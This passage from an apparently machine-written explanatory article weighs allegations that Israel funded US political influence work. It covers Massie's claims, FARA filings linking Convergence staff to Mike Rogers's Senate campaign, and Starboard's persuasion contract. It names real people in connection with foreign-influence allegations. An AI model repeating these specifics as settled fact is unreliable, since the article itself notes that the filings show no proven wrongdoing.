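Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, came closest to repeating Newkirk's accusation. He told the Washington Examiner that Israel was paying influencers to go after anyone who threatened its subsidies, and that he had faced a multimillion-dollar online campaign. The newspaper connected that campaign to pro-Israel groups' efforts to oust him. American groups may lawfully fund such efforts with American money, so Massie's experience supports Newkirk's accusation only if some of the money came from Israel. Massie also doubted Vance's motives, suggesting that Vance wanted to distance himself from the administration's policy before the 2028 election.

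Newkirk attacked the campaign from the left, as part of his case against American support for the war in Gaza. Bannon and Vance were more worried about Israeli influence within their own movement. The *Journal* also found Israeli work aimed at the left, which makes it less surprising that the texts reached Democrats. Yoav Davis, who founded the Instagram account @Jews_of_NY, runs a marketing company that has a contract with Israel. On a visit to Jerusalem's Pride parade in June, he told his followers that Israel was the safest place in the Middle East for LGBTQ people. Davis does not disclose whether Israel paid for his posts or travel, and he did not respond to the *Journal*. His work has no known connection to the Arizona race.

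After Trump accused China of trying to meddle in American elections, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted that Israel was running an extensive campaign of its own, citing *Time*'s report on Parscale. Araghchi had an obvious interest in discrediting Israel, but readers could take that into account because he posted as Iran's foreign minister, whereas Jessica could not do the same with John when they texted.

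### The Michigan filings

On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* (2026) described a possible connection between Clock Tower X and the Senate campaign of Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican running against the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed. Abigail Ronson and Jesse Stokes, whom Drop Site News had linked to Rogers, had each filed a short form under the firm's registration. Individuals file these forms when they work for a registered agent's foreign client.

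Drop Site reported that Ronson had worked as a spokesperson for Rogers and that both she and Stokes worked for Convergence Media, one of the campaign's vendors. It also found metadata suggesting that Stokes had written campaign press releases. Metadata records details such as a document's author, but it can name the wrong person, for instance when someone reuses a colleague's template. A Rogers spokesperson had told the *Daily Beast* in June that Ronson was not on the campaign's staff. Both accounts could be true if Ronson spoke for the campaign while employed by Convergence.

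Of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team in May, 14 were Convergence employees, according to Responsible Statecraft. Mike Shields, whose other firm also received Israeli money, leads Convergence. Because Convergence supplied most of its client's team and also works for Republican campaigns, it was quite likely to have someone doing both.

The filings show that Ronson and Stokes were part of Clock Tower X's project for Israel. As EconoTimes points out, they don't show that Israel financed, directed or influenced any work for Rogers. Federal law generally lets an American work for a foreign client and a candidate at the same time, as long as the client doesn't pay for or direct the campaign's work. Evidence of a violation would have to be something like an invoice charging Havas for campaign work, or a message from an Israeli official about what Rogers should say. A campaign spokesperson did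 not immediately say whether the campaign knew about the arrangement.

Rogers also had a political reason to avoid help from Israel. In August his allies asked AIPAC not to advertise for him, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), because they feared its public support would cost him votes. AIPAC then shelved a finished video attacking El-Sayed, whom it had already spent more than $30 million trying to defeat. If a firmly pro-Israel Republican thought an American group's support would hurt him in a general election, texts from Israel's contractor would have been an even riskier way to help a Democrat win a primary in Tempe.

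### Starboard and the midterms

Starboard, the company that Israel hired for the "persuasion pilot", also has Republican connections. Shaw reports that the company has collected thousands of dollars from Trump's joint fundraising committee and runs conservative outlets such as PolitiBrawl. Starboard says it acquired the user base of Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, in 2023 and sold the platform the following year. It could therefore test messages for Israel on people who joined Parler, though it is unclear whether it will use their details for this contract.

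The contract looks poorly designed for influencing the midterms, although Starboard signed it on 13 October, three weeks before the vote. If the 120-day pilot began that day, it would run until 10 February 2027, with more than four-fifths of it after election day. Choosing an audience and measuring its opinions would also have taken up some of the three weeks.

Starboard doesn't look like a replacement for Clock Tower X either, because its whole contract is worth about a ninth of what Havas agreed to pay Parscale's firm each month. The payment schedule in Havas's order ended in October. If Israel has kept Clock Tower X on since then, the firm's later FARA filings should show the new terms and any further payments to SparkFire.
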